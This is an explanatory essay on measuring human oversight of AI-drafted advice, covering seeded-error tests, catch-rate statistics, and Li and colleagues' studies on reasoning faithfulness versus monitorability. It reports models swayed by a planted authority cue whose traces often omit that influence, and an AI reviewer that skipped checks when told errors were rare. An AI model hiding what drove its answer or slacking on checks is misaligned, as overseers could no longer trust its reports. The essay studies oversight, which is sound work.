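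The override rate is the share of drafts that supervisors reject or change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing it with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing it. But the two rates can match without any useful review. Suppose two supervisors in the invented service each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 100. One rejects 80 wrong drafts and 20 correct ones. The other picks drafts at random and rejects about 10 wrong ones and 90 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10%, the same as the machine's error rate, but the first catches 80% of the wrong drafts and the second catches about 10%.

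A low override rate can also mean that reviewers are afraid to override. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes Polish employment offices where staff rarely corrected an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves.

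An absence of incidents is the weakest evidence that review works, because people can count only the incidents they notice. A client who is wrongly told that she cannot appeal may never find out that the advice was wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that people may stay silent because they don't know how to object or fear the consequences.

Asking supervisors how confident they feel doesn't help much in checking whether review works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

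### Seeding known errors

A manager can measure the catch rate by placing known mistakes among real cases and counting how many the supervisors find. The Dutch authority and ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, both recommend this method, which they call mystery shopping.

Tests of review can show that reviewers miss errors. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

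A catch rate depends heavily on which errors the manager plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. People's catch rates also vary by type of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, 63% of participants spotted an expired drug and 55% spotted an incorrect one.

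The error in the appeal draft is also an omission, so a test made up of wrong dates and wrong sums would be a poor measure of whether supervisors catch omissions. The manager can copy the mix of errors in the supervisors' log, but the log contains only errors that somebody caught at the time. She should add some that were found later, through complaints or second reviews.

Supervisors may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that in most proficiency tests in forensic laboratories, analysts know they are being tested, which may inflate accuracy. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a Houston laboratory instead submits mock cases that mimic real casework. Airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and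 to identify those who miss too much. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

Too many seeds can change the behaviour that the manager wants to measure. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. When they told it the true error rate, 2%, it checked nothing in three cases out of four. That experiment didn't involve people, but supervisors may also check less when errors are rare. If a better model made ten errors in 1,000 drafts, adding 50 seeds in one week would raise the share of wrong drafts from 1% to nearly 6%. Adding five a week for ten weeks would raise it only to 1.5%.

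### Keeping seeded errors away from clients

A supervisor will approve some of the seeded errors, so something other than her judgement has to keep them from reaching clients. The simplest protection is to use a fictional client, or a closed case with the identifying details changed, so that nobody is waiting for the reply. The invented service could add these safeguards:

1. The sending software blocks every reply with a seeded case number, and the manager tests the block before each batch.
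2. The adviser named on the file knows about the test, so she won't repeat the wrong advice to someone else.
3. The screen shows the supervisor the planted error as soon as she has made her decision, so she doesn't carry a false rule into her next case.
4. Staff remove the seeds from the service's statistics, stored answers and any examples that they give the model.

Reviewing 50 seeds at four minutes each takes the supervisors three hours and 20 minutes. Writing them takes longer, perhaps 25 hours at half an hour each. Seeding can also reduce trust. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The manager should tell supervisors that seeding takes place but not when, and use the results to improve training and workloads before she uses them to judge individuals.

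### What 30 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose the supervisors catch 30 of the 50 seeded errors. Their observed catch rate, *p*, is 60%, but another 50 seeds might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range for the underlying rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the numerator is 0.638 ± 0.141 and the denominator is 1.077, so the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If supervisors catch real errors at a rate in this range, between 28 and 54 of the 100 wrong drafts reach clients each week.

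An interval this wide supports few conclusions. If the catch rate rose to 35 out of 50 after a training course, the improvement could easily be chance. With 120 catches out of 200 seeds, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, but it would still account only for random variation. Unrealistic seeds would bias the result however many there were, and if only two supervisors reviewed all 50 seeds, the catch rate might not apply to their colleagues.

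Finding no errors also leaves room for doubt. Suppose specialists check 100 randomly chosen replies that went to clients and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 30 wrong replies in every 1,000. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of cases. The same limit applies to the AMIE clinic study, in which supervisors stopped none of 100 chats.

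This calculation assumes that the specialists would have found every error in the 100 replies. If they find only 60% of errors, the upper limit rises to about 5%. If nobody checked the replies and the manager merely received no complaints, the calculation doesn't apply.

### Second reviews, outcomes and random assignment

Seeds measure how well supervisors catch invented errors. To estimate how often supervisors catch real ones, the manager can have a second supervisor review a sample of drafts without knowing what the first decided. The sample must include some rejected drafts in their original form, or the second supervisor could guess the first one's decision.

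Suppose the first supervisors correctly reject 60 wrong drafts in a week and approve 895 others. If the second supervisor checks a random 200 of the approved drafts and finds nine wrong (4.5%), then about 40 wrong drafts got through in total. The first supervisors therefore caught about 60 of 100 wrong drafts, a catch rate of 60%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate could be from about 45% to 74%. At ten minutes a draft, the 200 reviews take about 33 hours.

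The second supervisor will miss errors too. *FAST²* (2017), a paper on screening research papers, cites an estimate that a human reviewer finds about 70% of the relevant ones. If the second supervisor finds 70% of the errors left after the first review, the nine she found imply about 13 such errors in the sample, and the first supervisors' estimated catch rate falls to 51%. It falls further if she and the first supervisors share a mistaken belief, such as that the one-month limit is absolute.

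The two reviewers also need the same definition of a wrong draft. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. *FAST²* describes using a third reviewer to settle disagreements, which adds to the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing. That would help a later reviewer tell a considered approval from a careless one.

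The service can also follow up on what happened to clients, but the outcomes it sees depend on the advice it gave. If it wrongly tells a client that she can appeal, the tribunal will reject the appeal and reveal the mistake. If it wrongly tells her that she can't, she will probably drop the case, and no tribunal will rule on it. Follow-up therefore tends to miss the more harmful error. The manager can reduce this bias by having a specialist recheck a random sample of cases in which the service told clients they couldn't do something, early enough for them to act if the advice was wrong.

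Courts face the same difficulty, which statisticians call selective labels. If a judge requires bail money, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment can partly overcome this. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in 948 randomly chosen hearings and decided without it in another 943. Defendants did not know which group they were in. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups, but not either rate on its own.

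Judges agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and would have matched it in 69.9% when they didn't, but their decisions were no more accurate when they saw it. A manager who tracked only agreement would have thought the algorithm was helping.

The invented service's seven-week trial of review with and without the trace also relies on random assignment. Adding 50 seeded errors a week would shorten the trial to less than five weeks but make errors more common than usual. Supervisors may carry habits from one screen to the other, which would make the two look more alike than they are.

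### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A planted-cue test measures whether reasoning discloses an influence, while seeded errors measure whether supervisors catch mistakes. Two studies by Li and colleagues show why the manager shouldn't assume that a good result on one means a good result on the other.

In their first study, the researchers had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They fed the model's reasoning back into it and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer calculates. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether the reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes worked well, but classifiers given only the words worked about equally well, so the probes may have detected only the text fed into the model.

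So the researchers found the direction in the model's activations that the probe associated with identifying a flaw, and replaced the values along it with an average. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with random directions. It also removed the step from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained it. The first result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the second met it. Li and colleagues treat this as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, though not proof of it.

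The jury of three language models then labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. Its label matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. With a stricter marking scheme, the jury went from accepting too many analyses as correct to accepting almost none.

A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labeller more than the jury did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two judges agree as often as chance would predict and one when they always agree. Kappa was 0.56 between the expert and the labeller, and about 0.15 between the jury and either of them. The material evidently contained information that the jury failed to use.

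The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without a hint but chose a wrong answer when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured it. For example, without the hint, the model correctly answered that Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but with the hint it chose an answer about trade routes.

A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, but so did the rule that used only the final answer. The researchers also tried to find where in the model the professor had his effect. They copied activations from the run without him into the run with him, and checked whether this pushed the model back towards the right answer more in cases he had swayed than in similar cases he hadn't. None of their seven tests established where the effect occurred. The professor appeared in 73% of the selected traces, but the researchers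 could not tell whether those mentions reflected how he had influenced the answer.

The first study therefore offers some evidence of faithfulness, but its reviewer failed. The reviewer in the second study succeeded, though nobody could confirm that the traces were faithful. Neither result is strong, and Li and colleagues say that they have not shown the two properties to be fully independent.

Their samples are also small and selective. The researchers' choice of test cases for the jury overrepresented its errors, and one person labelled most of the analyses. The interventions produced readable verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs. The 22 cases came from those where copying activations had a strong effect, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy of 84.6%. In exploratory tests, a jury of models from three companies separated correct analyses from the rest better than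 the baseline did, although one of the three models often returned no usable vote.

The basic point doesn't depend much on these experiments, because a supervisor can miss an error shown in a faithful trace, or catch one even when the trace is unfaithful.

Li and colleagues accept the objection that imperfect reasoning traces are still useful. They oppose only treating progress on faithfulness as progress on monitorability. They also respond to the objection that stronger monitors will close the gap. They expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors, but a monitor can succeed without showing that the trace was faithful. Agreement with human labels also can't certify monitors that may be better than people, so researchers will need another way to establish the right answer, such as running the attack that an analysis describes.

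### A licensing statement for the invented service

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model's reasoning should attach a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and the evidence examined, and marks each link from the model to the reviewer as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if at least one of those links is assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

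In their own example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The second study justifies using the monitor, in cases like those tested, to flag answers that an authority has swayed. It doesn't justify showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, even though 73% of the traces mentioned the professor.

The statement below uses the invented service's results. Supervisors in the seeded test saw the client's file, the draft and the written rationale.

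| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Use | Review of 1,000 AI-drafted replies a week for debt and benefits advisers |
| Properties claimed | The stated reasoning discloses what influenced the draft; supervisors catch wrong drafts |
| Evidence | 400 past cases with a colleague's opinion added; 50 seeded errors |
| Model → reasoning | **Unsupported.** Of 60 replies that moved to the colleague's opinion, 24 traces (40%) and 7 written rationales (12%) mention it |
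| File, draft and rationale → supervisor | **Supported.** Supervisors caught 30 of 50 seeded errors (60%; interval 46% to 72%). Rejecting as many drafts at random would catch about 10% |
| Seeded errors → real errors | **Assumed.** Blind second review would test this |
| Rationale → better review | **Assumed.** Random assignment to review with and without it would test this |
| Licensed | Supervisors catch about half to three-quarters of errors like the seeded ones |
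| Conditionally licensed | Between 28 and 54 of the 100 wrong drafts reach clients each week; the rationale helps supervisors catch errors |
| Not licensed | Telling clients or regulators that the rationale shows why the AI gave its advice |

Under the three marks, a claim can get a better mark if nobody tests it. If the manager had never run the planted-cue test, she could have marked the first link as assumed, and the claim about why the AI gave its advice would have been conditionally licensed. Because she ran the test, the claim doesn't have that status. Li and colleagues ask authors to say how each assumed link could be tested, which helps, but a regulator should still ask why nobody has tested it.

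"Supported" can also sound more reassuring than it should. The supervisors earned that mark by doing far better than chance, but at a catch rate of 60%, 40 clients a week still get wrong advice. Anyone who quotes the statement should also quote the catch rate.
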